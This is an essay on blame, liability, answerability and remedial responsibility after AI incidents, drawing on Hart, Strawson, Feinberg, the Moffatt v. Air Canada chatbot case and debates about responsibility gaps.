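# Blame and its alternatives after AI incidents: desert, liability, answerability and remedial responsibility

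## The questions people ask after an AI system causes harm

Accountability for AI incidents concerns what people owe one another when an artificial intelligence system causes harm, such as when an automated car hits a pedestrian or a lender's software rejects a creditworthy applicant. The most familiar response is blame, which holds that someone did wrong and should face the anger of others, apologise and perhaps go to prison. Lawyers and philosophers have also worked out responses that don't require anyone to have done wrong, including duties to pay for the harm, explain it and repair it. Philosophers disagree about how often blame fits AI incidents, partly because people use the word "responsible" for blame and for all of these duties.

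### What counts as an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined "AI incident" after a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. The definition, set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm falls under health and financial loss under property. The definition includes misuse, whether intentional or not, but excludes near misses, which Perset and Aranda class as "hazards".

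The words "series of events" matter because small incidents can add up to a serious one, as when a lender's software wrongly refuses a thousand applicants and no single refusal looks like an accident.

Here, "AI incident" has the slightly narrower meaning of an event, or a pattern of decisions, in which the use of an AI system harms people or violates their rights. This excludes, for example, a copyright dispute over training data that arises before anyone uses the system. Neither definition requires fault, so an incident can happen even if everyone involved behaved well.

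### The chain behind a system

Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour. One company supplied the scans used to train the system, and another, the model developer, trained it. A manufacturer built the trained model into a product. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on or for other people. A radiologist operates it, and a regulator may have approved it for sale. A chatbot also has a user, who types the questions. The person harmed may be the user or, like the patient, may never touch the system. One organisation can have several of these roles, and each organisation contains many people. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) lists data scientists, designers, programmers, safety engineers and corporate managers, among others.

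Philosophers call the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people influence the outcome that nobody can easily trace it, accurately or fairly, to any one of them. The problem is older than machine learning. In *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry on science and technology, the philosopher Deborah Johnson points to ordinary computer programs with millions of lines of code, which no one person can be expected to understand fully.

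Why not hold the AI system itself responsible? No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so they cannot have legal duties or owe damages. Most philosophers also deny that AI systems are moral agents. Some cite a lack of consciousness, and others a lack of understanding. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. They write "decisions*" and "actions*" with an asterisk to distinguish a machine's outputs from what people decide and do. Companies, by contrast, are legal persons, and the prevailing view in philosophy is that they can also be moral agents.

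### Hart's sea captain

In 1967, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published the standard account of what "responsible" can mean. It opens with a story about a ship's captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses the ship with everyone aboard.

The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role responsibility, meaning the duties that come with a position. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to understand and control them. The courts found him criminally responsible for his negligence and legally responsible for the deaths and the lost property. Hart called this last sense liability, and he included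 moral responsibility for the deaths in it.

Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, draws attention to a point of grammar in Hart's discussion. Saying that a living person *was* responsible for a disaster is a remark about cause, while saying that the person *is* responsible is a remark about liability the person still has. The two are easy to confuse just after an accident, when people are looking for both the cause and the culprit.

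Porter and colleagues adapt Hart's scheme to AI. They keep cause, role and legal liability, leave out capacity because they assume the people involved have it, and list moral responsibility separately. To be causally responsible, an actor needs only to be *a* cause of the outcome, meaning that the actor's contribution was a necessary element in a set of conditions that were together sufficient for it. By that test, the captain's drinking and the storm can both be causes, and so can a developer's choice of training data, a hospital's decision to buy the product and a radiologist's hurried glance.

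Someone can cause harm in this sense without being to blame. Johnson gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack. Her failure to stop caused the crash, but she may deserve no blame for it. Some safety investigators worry that readers will miss this difference. NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, advises people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its strong association with blame. Porter and colleagues think the worry is overstated, as long as investigators remember that causing a harm is only one of the conditions for being liable or blameworthy. Their approach seems better, because an investigator who cannot discuss causes will have trouble preventing the next accident.

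### Four questions in place of one

Hart distinguishes several senses of responsibility, but his heading of liability still covers things that don't always occur together in practice. Johnson's entry, for example, describes a liable person as one whom others expect to pay damages or make compensation, "or sometimes explain". After an AI incident, it helps to ask four questions separately.

The question of desert is who deserves blame. A person deserves a response such as blame or punishment because of what they did, regardless of whether the response does any good. Roughly, they must have done wrong with enough control and knowledge, and without an excuse.

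People ask who must pay for the harm. This is a question about liability, which is a duty, usually a legal one, to bear the cost of a harm. Liability sometimes depends on fault, but strict liability applies even when no one was at fault.

One question is who must explain the harm. A person or organisation is answerable when others can legitimately demand that it explain and justify its part in what happened. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener stresses in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* that answerability implies no blame in advance. Whether blame follows depends on how good the answer is.

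Who must put things right? Remedial responsibility is a duty to repair a bad situation, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

The answers can point to different people. If Hart's captain had drowned, nobody could have punished him, but his employer could still have compensated the families. The employer would also have had to explain why it gave him the ship, since earlier incidents in his career had shown that he was not a responsible person. It might even have deserved blame for that decision.

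*Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) takes up the philosopher J. R. Lucas's complaint that traditional accounts of responsibility make blame too central. Lucas observed that in ordinary life, people often want to know who is responsible so that they can ask that person why he did it. Gardner holds that the ability to answer for oneself is the basic kind of responsibility, and that Hart gave too much relative weight to the consequences that may follow from it.

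Authors use the word "accountability" for different items on this list. Porter and colleagues use it narrowly, defining a morally accountable person as one who deserves resentment or indignation and the blame that goes with them. Other philosophers connect it with explanation instead. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the field, describes one scheme in which a "public accountability gap" means that people cannot get reasons for the actions that affect them, while a "culpability gap" means that there is no one to blame. In this report, accountability covers every way of holding someone to account, including blame.

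### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small claim over an air fare, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, shows how widely the four answers can differ. The facts come from the decision by Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (Rivers, 2024).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for customers after a death in the immediate family. According to the reply, of which Moffatt kept a screenshot, a customer who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website. Under the policy on that page, however, Air Canada did not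 give the reduced rate to people who applied after their trip.

Moffatt booked the flight out for $794.98 and, a few days later, the flight back for $845.38 (all sums in Canadian dollars). An airline employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said whether a customer could apply for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90-day limit, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

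Air Canada argued before the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that the terms of its tariff protected it. It also argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Later summaries often present his description as the airline's own claim. He found that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

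To succeed in the claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance led to a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all five. He answered the objection that the correct policy was one click away by saying that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The defence based on the tariff failed because the airline never produced the relevant terms.

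Moffatt had asked for $880 and received less, because Rivers held that taxes and airport charges would have come on top of the $380 fares. He set the damages at $650.88 and added $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two tickets in fact add up to $1,640.36, and the decision uses $1,630.36, a slip that cost Moffatt ten dollars.)

There is some doubt about whether this was an AI incident. The OECD's incident monitor lists it as one, in a machine-written entry titled *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024). But National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* reports that a spokesperson for the airline said the chatbot dated from before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence on how the chatbot worked. The doubt matters little here, because Rivers would have decided the case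 the same way if the incorrect advice had appeared on an ordinary web page.

Air Canada is the ready answer to three of the four questions. It had to pay. It was also responsible for explaining the error, because it ran the chatbot and nobody else was in a position to say where the wrong answer came from. It never explained, and the tribunal did not order it to. But Rivers could count silence against the airline, and when it offered no evidence of its own about the bereavement fare, he inferred that such evidence would not have helped it and accepted Moffatt's figure. Air Canada was also the party that needed to put things right, by returning Moffatt's money and correcting the chatbot for the next grieving customer. The order covered only the money, so the correction depended on the airline acting on its representative's email.

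These questions are easy to answer partly because the supply chain was so short. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* lists Air Canada as both the alleged developer and the alleged deployer. If the airline had rented its chatbot from one company, which had built it on another company's model, there would have been more to dispute, at least about who should ultimately bear the cost.

It is much harder to say who deserves blame, even with a chain this short. Perhaps an employee wrote the misleading sentence years earlier, when it was true, or someone changed the policy without knowing that the chatbot needed changing too. Rivers named no such person and did not need to, because the finding of negligence was against the company. One could blame the company itself. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be moral agents, but they think a company's moral agency ultimately reduces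 to that of its individual members. On that view, someone who blames Air Canada must still work out which person to blame.

The best candidates for blame are the people at the airline who knew by February 2023 that the chatbot's words were misleading and still chose to refuse the refund. That choice is a fair ground for criticizing how the airline treated the complaint. Blaming someone for the wrong answer itself would require knowing who put it there and what that person knew about the policy, and the decision contains no evidence on either point.

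## What makes a person deserve blame

The tribunal could award Moffatt a refund without knowing who caused the chatbot's error. But whether a person deserves blame depends on what they did and on their state of mind.

### The form of a desert claim

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg published the standard analysis of desert in 1970. A claim about desert has three parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as "S deserves M in virtue of B". S is a person, M is a way of treating them, and B, the desert basis, is a fact about them. For instance, a student deserves a high grade in virtue of having written a good paper.

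Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on rules. Moffatt was legally entitled to $812.02, and a vicious grandson may be entitled to an inheritance he doesn't deserve.

Feinberg's requirement that the basis of desert be a fact about the person excludes less than it seems to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* points out, it can be a fact about an innocent man that punishing him would have good consequences, yet he doesn't deserve punishment for that reason. Some philosophers therefore add that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. This seems right for blame, but not for desert in general, since diners who fall ill after a restaurant carelessly serves them spoiled food deserve compensation for an illness they did not cause.

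A desert claim can also depend on a further justification, such as the good results of a practice. A school might hold that cheats deserve detention, but only because detention reduces cheating. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses "basic desert" for desert that needs no such justification. *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, by Caruso and Pereboom, defines it as deserving the pain or harm of blame simply for having done wrong, provided that the person knew or ought to have known it was wrong.

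### What blame is

If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. The example comes from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the starting point for most later work on blame. Strawson called resentment a "reactive attitude", meaning a response to the goodwill or ill will that people show one another. Indignation is the corresponding response to wrongs done to others, and guilt is the response to one's own wrongs. All three reflect a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of regard.

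Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes, such as resentment, with the "objective attitude", which means seeing a person as someone to manage, treat or train. He wrote that you can fight someone you see this way, but you cannot quarrel with him.

Many readers take Strawson to have held that the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe the obvious worry that, on this view, toddlers would become blameworthy if most people started to blame them. Defenders usually reply that only fitting reactions determine who is responsible.

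Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, define blame as an aversive attitude towards someone that rests on a belief that the person is blameworthy. They define it this way to allow for blame without strong feelings, as when someone calmly blames Nero for the burning of Rome. Blame often leads to angry words and demands for an apology, but a person can also blame someone in silence.

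### Deserved, fitting, fair and useful blame

An emotion is fitting when its object has the quality the emotion attributes to it. Fear of one's own shadow is unfitting, though not immoral, because a shadow, unlike a tiger, is not dangerous. Blame is fitting when the person blamed is blameworthy. Clarke argues in *Desert of Blame* that the same fact that makes blame fitting also makes it deserved, but that desert adds a consideration of justice. Someone who blames an innocent person does that person an injustice, even after weighing the evidence carefully.

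Deserved blame can still be unfair. If five engineers skip the same safety test and their manager reprimands only one, she may deserve the reprimand and still have a legitimate complaint about being singled out. If the manager had told them all to skip the test, the reprimand would also be hypocritical. Blame can also be deserved but useless, for example when the engineer has already recognized her mistake and changed how she works. These are reasons for other people not to express their blame, but they don't make her innocent.

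Philosophers disagree about whether silent blame needs to be deserved. Brink and Nelkin think that what a wrongdoer deserves must set back his interests in some way, which a private grudge often doesn't do. Clarke replies that a student can deserve a C whether the grade helps her, hurts her or makes no difference. On his view, people who blame a programmer for a crash that was someone else's fault do that programmer wrong, even if they never say a word.

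### Six conditions

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, 2018). Four more, which people often take for granted, are worth spelling out for AI incidents.

A blameworthy person must be a moral agent, able to reflect on reasons and act on a decision. An infant who is sick on your favourite shirt is not morally responsible for ruining it. Psychopaths and older children are harder cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), because they can act cruelly without fully appreciating moral norms.

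To deserve blame, a person must have had control over what they did. A man with Parkinson's disease whose tremor knocks a phone to the floor is a moral agent, but he doesn't deserve blame because he could not stop his hand from shaking.

Blame also depends on what a person knew. A nurse who injects a patient from a vial the factory mislabelled has full control of the syringe but does not know it contains the wrong drug. Her ignorance excuses her unless she is to blame for it, for instance because she ignored a recall notice.

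The person must also have done something wrong. Suppose a hospital manager switches off diagnostic software after hackers tamper with it, knowing that delayed diagnoses will harm some patients. If leaving it on would have harmed many more, she made the right choice and deserves no blame for the delay.

A person deserves blame for a harm only if their wrongdoing is connected to it. A developer who falsifies a test report deserves blame for doing so, but not for a tumour that went unnoticed because the hospital lost the patient's scan.

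Finally, the person must have no excuse. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse*, separates the judgement that an act is wrong from the judgement that the agent is to blame for it. An engineer who disables a safety check because a criminal is threatening to kill her child may knowingly do wrong, with some control over her actions, yet deserve little or no blame. She would have much less of an excuse if she had only been threatened with dismissal.

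In everyday speech, lack of control and lack of knowledge are also excuses. Strawson put "He didn't know" in the same group as "He was pushed", because the person still counts as a responsible adult in both cases. "He's only a child" belongs to a different group, because it is a reason to suspend ordinary resentment of him altogether.

### One engineer, four states of mind

Wrongdoers can be more or less culpable, and the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four levels. Suppose an engineer works on software that looks for tumours in hospital scans, and the software misses every tumour on images from one old make of scanner. The harm to patients is the same whatever she was thinking.

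In the worst version of the story, she created the fault on purpose. A man she hates goes to a hospital that uses the old scanners, and she wants his cancer to go unnoticed.

Now suppose she does not want to harm anyone, but has found the fault and releases the software anyway to meet a deadline. She acts knowingly, because she is practically certain that patients will go undiagnosed.

She is reckless if a colleague has warned her that the software might fail on old scanners and she releases it without checking. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the Code requires that disregard to be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.

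Or perhaps it never occurs to her that hospitals keep scanners for fifteen years, though any competent engineer would have asked how long they are used. She is negligent if she should have been aware of the risk and her failure to notice it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. This test is stricter than the one in civil claims such as Moffatt's, where an ordinary lack of reasonable care is enough.

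If she tested the software properly and no reasonable test would have found the fault, she is not culpable at all.

When a criminal law doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, so negligence isn't enough. The engineer can't reduce her state of mind to negligence just by refusing to open a test report, because the Code treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless she actually believes it doesn't exist.

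Foreseeing harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. All tumour-detection software misses some tumours, and an engineer who chooses a sensible alarm threshold can be practically certain that hers will too. She has done nothing wrong if the software is good enough to be worth using and she is honest about its limits.

### Tracing, and whether negligence deserves blame

The captain in Hart's example may have been too drunk to steer when the storm came, but people still blame him because he chose to drink. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that a person who lacks control or knowledge at the time of a harm can still deserve blame for it because of an earlier choice.

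Manuel Vargas objects that people often could not have known what their earlier choice would lead to. Suppose the engineer who overlooked the old scanners had skipped an optional talk on hospital equipment two years before she joined the project. The talk would have prevented the mistake, but she had no reason to think so. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Timpe 2018) offers two strategies for answering Vargas and argues that tracing is much less problematic once the knowledge condition is examined more closely. It does seem that blame requires only fairly rough foresight. The captain could not have predicted this particular storm, but needed to know only that drunk captains lose ships. The engineer did not have even that general warning when she skipped the talk.

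Some philosophers would say the engineer doesn't deserve blame for the oversight, and they argue for this with a regress. Ignorance excuses people unless they are culpable for it, and they are culpable for it only if it came from an earlier failure for which they were culpable. If they were ignorant then too, the same condition applies to that ignorance, so they are culpable only if the chain leads back to something they did knowing it was wrong. This view is called volitionism. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland 2020) states it as the claim that people are culpable for ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. The engineer was never aware of that, so on this view her ignorance excuses her.

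Attributionists, whom Wieland describes as rivals to this view, think blame depends instead on whether the ignorance came from a lack of moral concern. In their view, the engineer deserves blame if she didn't think about old scanners because she didn't much care what happened to patients in poorer hospitals, but not if she cared a great deal and had a lapse.

Rudy takes a third approach in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*. He thinks volitionists understand control too narrowly, and that control can consist in having the relevant capacities. On a view of this kind, the engineer deserves blame if she had the ability and a fair opportunity to notice the risk, even if she never chose to ignore it.

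Rudy's approach is closest to how people ordinarily talk about a surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient, or a parent who forgets a child in a hot car. Its weakness is that someone able to notice a risk may fail to notice it for no reason, and it is hard to say why that failure is her fault rather than bad luck. Definitions of basic desert reflect the same dispute. Caruso and Pereboom include people who "should have been aware" that they were acting wrongly, while Pereboom's 2014 definition, quoted in the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, refers only to "an understanding of [the action's] moral status".

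Few people who build AI systems want to hurt anyone, and many of their mistakes are oversights. Responsibility gaps, which are harms that nobody is to blame for, will therefore be much more common if negligence is never enough for blame than if it sometimes is.

### Moral luck

Two drivers look at their phones for the same three seconds, on similar streets. One hits and kills a child. The other meets nobody and drives home. Most people blame the driver who killed much more, although the only difference between the two was outside their control. (The puzzle is about careless drivers. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own is not blameworthy at all.)

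This is a case of moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in 1976. It conflicts with the Control Principle, the idea that people are open to moral assessment only for what is in their control. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, takes such cases as evidence that people often judge by outcomes rather than control. Strawson had similarly written that the strength of indignation generally depends both on how large the injury seems and on how far the person willed it or was indifferent to it.

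One solution is that the two drivers are equally blameworthy, but one is to blame for more: a death as well as a risk. This assumes that outcomes don't affect how blameworthy someone is, which not everyone accepts. Lee (2021), in *Blameworthiness and the Outcomes of One's Actions*, distinguishes two arguments for that assumption, one from the Control Principle and one from what being blameworthy means. Lee argues that a recent version of the second, the "Engagement View", cannot establish it alone. The same puzzle arises when two companies release equally untested software and only one company's software kills someone.

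### Sceptics about desert, and blame for the sake of its effects

Caruso and Pereboom deny that anyone ever deserves blame in the basic sense, because they think it requires a kind of control over one's actions that human beings don't have. If earlier causes determine what a person does, the person is not the ultimate source of the action, and if chance determines it, the person doesn't control it. Caruso and Pereboom would keep the forward-looking parts of holding people responsible, such as helping wrongdoers to improve and repairing relationships. They would also keep civil liability and demands for explanation, neither of which depends on basic desert.

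Strawson answered that people excuse one another for specific reasons, such as ignorance, and never because all behaviour has causes. He also thought that people could not give up the reactive attitudes even if a theory recommended it. A sceptic can accept this and still say that a reaction people can't help having may be undeserved.

If the sceptics are right, nobody deserves blame for anything, including murder and AI incidents. So the claim that AI incidents in particular rarely involve deserved blame is interesting only if people sometimes deserve blame for other things.

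Other philosophers justify blame by what it achieves. Daniel Dennett argues that the threat of punishment deters imperfect but roughly rational people, and that holding people responsible is the best available way to reduce wrongdoing with tolerable drawbacks. Victoria McGeer thinks blame also teaches people to recognize moral reasons. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist, although he complained that talk of social utility alone leaves out "something vital".

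Gogoshin also judges blame by its effects, and thinks it works poorly. People who fear blame may learn to avoid blame instead of harm, like a driver who keeps to the speed limit only because of the fines. She cites the philosopher Bruce Waller's example of Toyota, which once fired assembly-line workers for their mistakes. The workers hid defects, and the cars were badly made. Later the company welcomed reports of problems and looked for causes in the production process, and quality improved dramatically. We can't tell from this one case how much of the improvement came from ending blame and how much from other changes in the factories, but Waller describes a similar result in air traffic control, where errors fell after managers stopped treating them as individual negligence.

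A more basic objection to justifying blame by its effects is that blaming an innocent person can also have good effects. Suppose that after a fatal crash, a company publicly fires a junior engineer who had nothing to do with the fault. The public calms down and her colleagues start testing more carefully, but these results do not make her deserve the blame.

Dennett and Vargas can answer this objection because they judge the whole practice of blame by its effects, not each case. In their view, people should blame only those who deserve it, and should keep this practice because it works better than the alternatives. A practice that allowed people to blame innocent engineers would presumably lose public trust and stop working. That may well be true, but it makes an engineer's protection depend on whether anyone finds out that the engineer was innocent.

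## The argument that AI incidents seldom leave anyone who deserves blame

If only guilty people should face blame, it matters how many AI incidents have a guilty person behind them. Several philosophers think that few do. Put together from their papers, the argument is:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it, could have foreseen it, and did something wrong that led to it.
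2. In most AI incidents, no individual in the chain behind the system meets all of these conditions for the particular harm that occurred.
3. The AI system does not deserve blame, because it is not a moral agent.
4. The organisation that built or used the system is not a fit target for blame either.
5. So most AI incidents leave no one who deserves blame.

The opening premise is a short version of the conditions in the previous section, so most of the dispute is about the others.

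### Machines that go on learning

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for harms caused by machines that learn. He began with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do in normal use. An operator who has the manual can control the machine and takes on responsibility for the results. Common knowledge serves as the manual for a candle, so someone who burns down a house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

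No one can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing. Matthias imagined an office tower whose lifts learn by trial and error where people will be waiting. One day they strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had adjusted their own settings since installation. It also could not have prevented all mistakes by design, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be morally or legally responsible for what it does.

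Many AI systems now stop learning before release, so a developer can test the exact version that customers will use. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it because, as Matthias also pointed out, people can find out what a neural network will do only by trying it, and no one can try every case.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow found nobody suitable to try in the pilot's place. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices reflect their work. He compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult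 children do. The commander ordered the flight but did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

His conclusion covers fewer cases than it may seem to. He made an exception for negligent design. He also accepted that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like artillery in this respect. By that standard, a company that sends out self-driving cars takes responsibility for the risk, unless the cars make choices in a much stronger sense than a guided missile does.

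### Danaher's retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separated two questions that Matthias had treated together: who should pay for the harm a robot does, and who deserves punishment for it. Danaher's argument has six steps.

1. When an agent causes harm, people want to punish that agent or someone responsible for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
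2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more harm.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. But neither the robots nor their makers will be appropriate targets.
5. If people want someone to punish and no one is an appropriate target, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create a retribution gap.

Danaher thinks gaps in payment are easier to fill than gaps in guilt. A victim may lose a negligence claim because the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen what its robot would do. But a legislature can introduce strict liability, which removes the need to prove foresight. It can also make one party pay for what another does, or set up an insurance fund that compensates victims directly. Money is just as useful to the victim whoever it comes from. However, a law that orders a company to pay for an unforeseeable accident does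 not make anyone at the company guilty of it.

The claim that makers are not appropriate targets of blame needs the most defence, and Danaher defends only a modest version of it. He says that blaming them will become difficult but will still be right in some cases. One difficulty is that they usually neither intend the harm nor recklessly ignore it. Another is that even if they are slightly to blame, a slight fault spread over a large team does not match the seriousness of a death.

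Someone who believes in retribution might reply that there is no gap here at all. If nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what frustrated people will do. They may find a scapegoat, or lose their trust in a legal system that never convicts anyone. (He adds that opponents of retribution might see an opportunity to argue for something better.)

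One proposal for filling the gap would treat a robot company's senior managers like military commanders, who answer for the crimes of their troops. Danaher cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. Yamashita, a Japanese general, was executed after the Second World War for atrocities by his soldiers in the Philippines, though communications had broken down and he may not have known about them. Holding managers to the same rule would give the public someone to punish who might not deserve it.

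### Foreseeing the kind of accident

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that people can be responsible for things they no longer control. Its example is a woman who knows she has epilepsy, decides to drive, and injures a cyclist when she has a seizure at the wheel. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but she knew the risk and chose to take it. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will hit someone, but knows, or ought to know, that such cars sometimes hit cyclists. This argument is a form of tracing, which bases blame for a harm on an earlier choice. The chapter allows that there may still be nobody responsible when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

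In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that whoever starts an AI system makes the last human decision before the harm, because the system does nothing until a person starts it. Calderonio also considers the system's mistakes foreseeable, because everyone knows that autonomous systems make them.

This argument seems to prove too much. Calderonio's own main example is an automated car factory whose robots find that a part is missing and improvise a replacement. Calderonio concedes that it may be unfair to put the whole responsibility for the resulting car on the person who pressed the button, who could not have foreseen what the robots would do. The driver with epilepsy knew roughly what would go wrong and who could get hurt, which is much more useful than knowing only that a machine may go wrong somehow.

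Sparrow thinks that when child soldiers kill civilians, no one is responsible, because the children are too young and their commanders do not control them. According to the Cambridge chapter, most people would hold the commanding officer responsible. The officer, who knows what armed children may do, does seem responsible. But this judgment may not carry over to self-driving cars, because giving a child a gun and sending him to war is already a terrible wrong, unlike lending someone a self-driving car.

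Da Silva describes critics who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, or at least that they are common. Himmelreich thinks most cases, properly described, involve someone with enough control to be responsible. Königs calls the gaps a "philosophical mirage" and attributes the harms to reckless or malicious developers and users. Kiener claims that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. These critics are right that people often have more control and foresight than Matthias allowed, but it doesn't follow that those people did anything wrong.

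### Thirty million trips

Suppose a driving system makes one fatal error in every 10 million trips, and a company runs it for 30 million trips. The expected number of deaths is 3. If the errors are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about e⁻³, or 5%. So the company can be 95% sure before the first trip that its system will kill someone, even though the risk on any one trip is tiny and nobody can say who will die or where.

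Matthias thought statistics like these were no help in deciding who is responsible, because they do not guarantee that a machine will work on a given occasion. But blame does not require anyone to foresee a particular death. A man who poisons one jar of baby food in a supermarket does not know which child will eat it, but he is to blame for that child's death. The company knows that about three people will die and could prevent their deaths by keeping the cars in the garage, so it has enough control and foresight to deserve blame.

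Whether it has done wrong depends on the alternatives. If human drivers would have killed nine people on the same trips, and the company has made its cars as safe as it can, using them saves about six lives. Nobody deserves blame for the three deaths. Simpson and Müller defend a similar view of military robots, which Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, summarizes. They would allow the robots if they endanger civilians less than human soldiers do, and if the risk is as low as technology can make it. If engineers rightly build a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years, and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000 years, no one is to blame. (The case is less comfortable if the six people saved are passengers and the three killed are cyclists, who never agreed to the exchange.)

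Small changes to the story make people blameworthy:

- Human drivers would have killed only one person, and the managers knew it but wanted to be first to market. They deserve blame for releasing the system and for the deaths that followed.
- An engineer reports that two of the three expected deaths will come from a fault in fog, which a cheap sensor would fix. The manager who refuses to buy the sensor is to blame for the deaths in fog, although she will never know the victims' names in advance.
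- The company advertises one fatal error in 100 million trips, which would mean 0.3 expected deaths. Its passengers have accepted only a tenth of the real risk, and whoever approved the false figure deserves blame for that even if, by luck, nobody dies.

The system is equally unpredictable in all these versions, so the claim that AI incidents seldom leave anyone to blame cannot rest on the unpredictability of AI. Whether the claim is true depends on how often the people behind these systems take reasonable care and tell the truth about the risks, which no philosophical argument can establish in advance.

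### Many hands

Now suppose that the three deaths resulted from twenty engineers each skipping a different test. Each omission adds a risk of one death in 200 million trips, or 0.15 expected deaths over the 30 million. Each engineer can truthfully say there is an 86% chance that their own omission killed nobody, even though the omissions together account for all three deaths.

If the engineers knew they ought to run the tests and skipped them, each deserves some blame, even though nineteen others did the same. Danaher is right that none of them deserves as much as a drunk driver who kills three people. But a large harm need not have one very guilty person behind it.

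The case is different if each engineer had a good reason to skip the test, such as a sensible belief that later checks would catch any fault. Twenty reasonable decisions do not add up to a wrong, so someone can deserve blame only for failing to consider their combined effect. Companies often give that job to a safety manager, who may have neglected it. If nobody had the job, the people who organised the work may be to blame for not assigning it.

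The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people, is a real case with many hands. The Cambridge chapter mentions a crew member who had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone who failed to check them, and designers who had left out lights in the captain's cabin. It concludes that several people were morally responsible, and that the hard part is working out how responsible each one was. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose account Da Silva quotes, stresses that the inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, while the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

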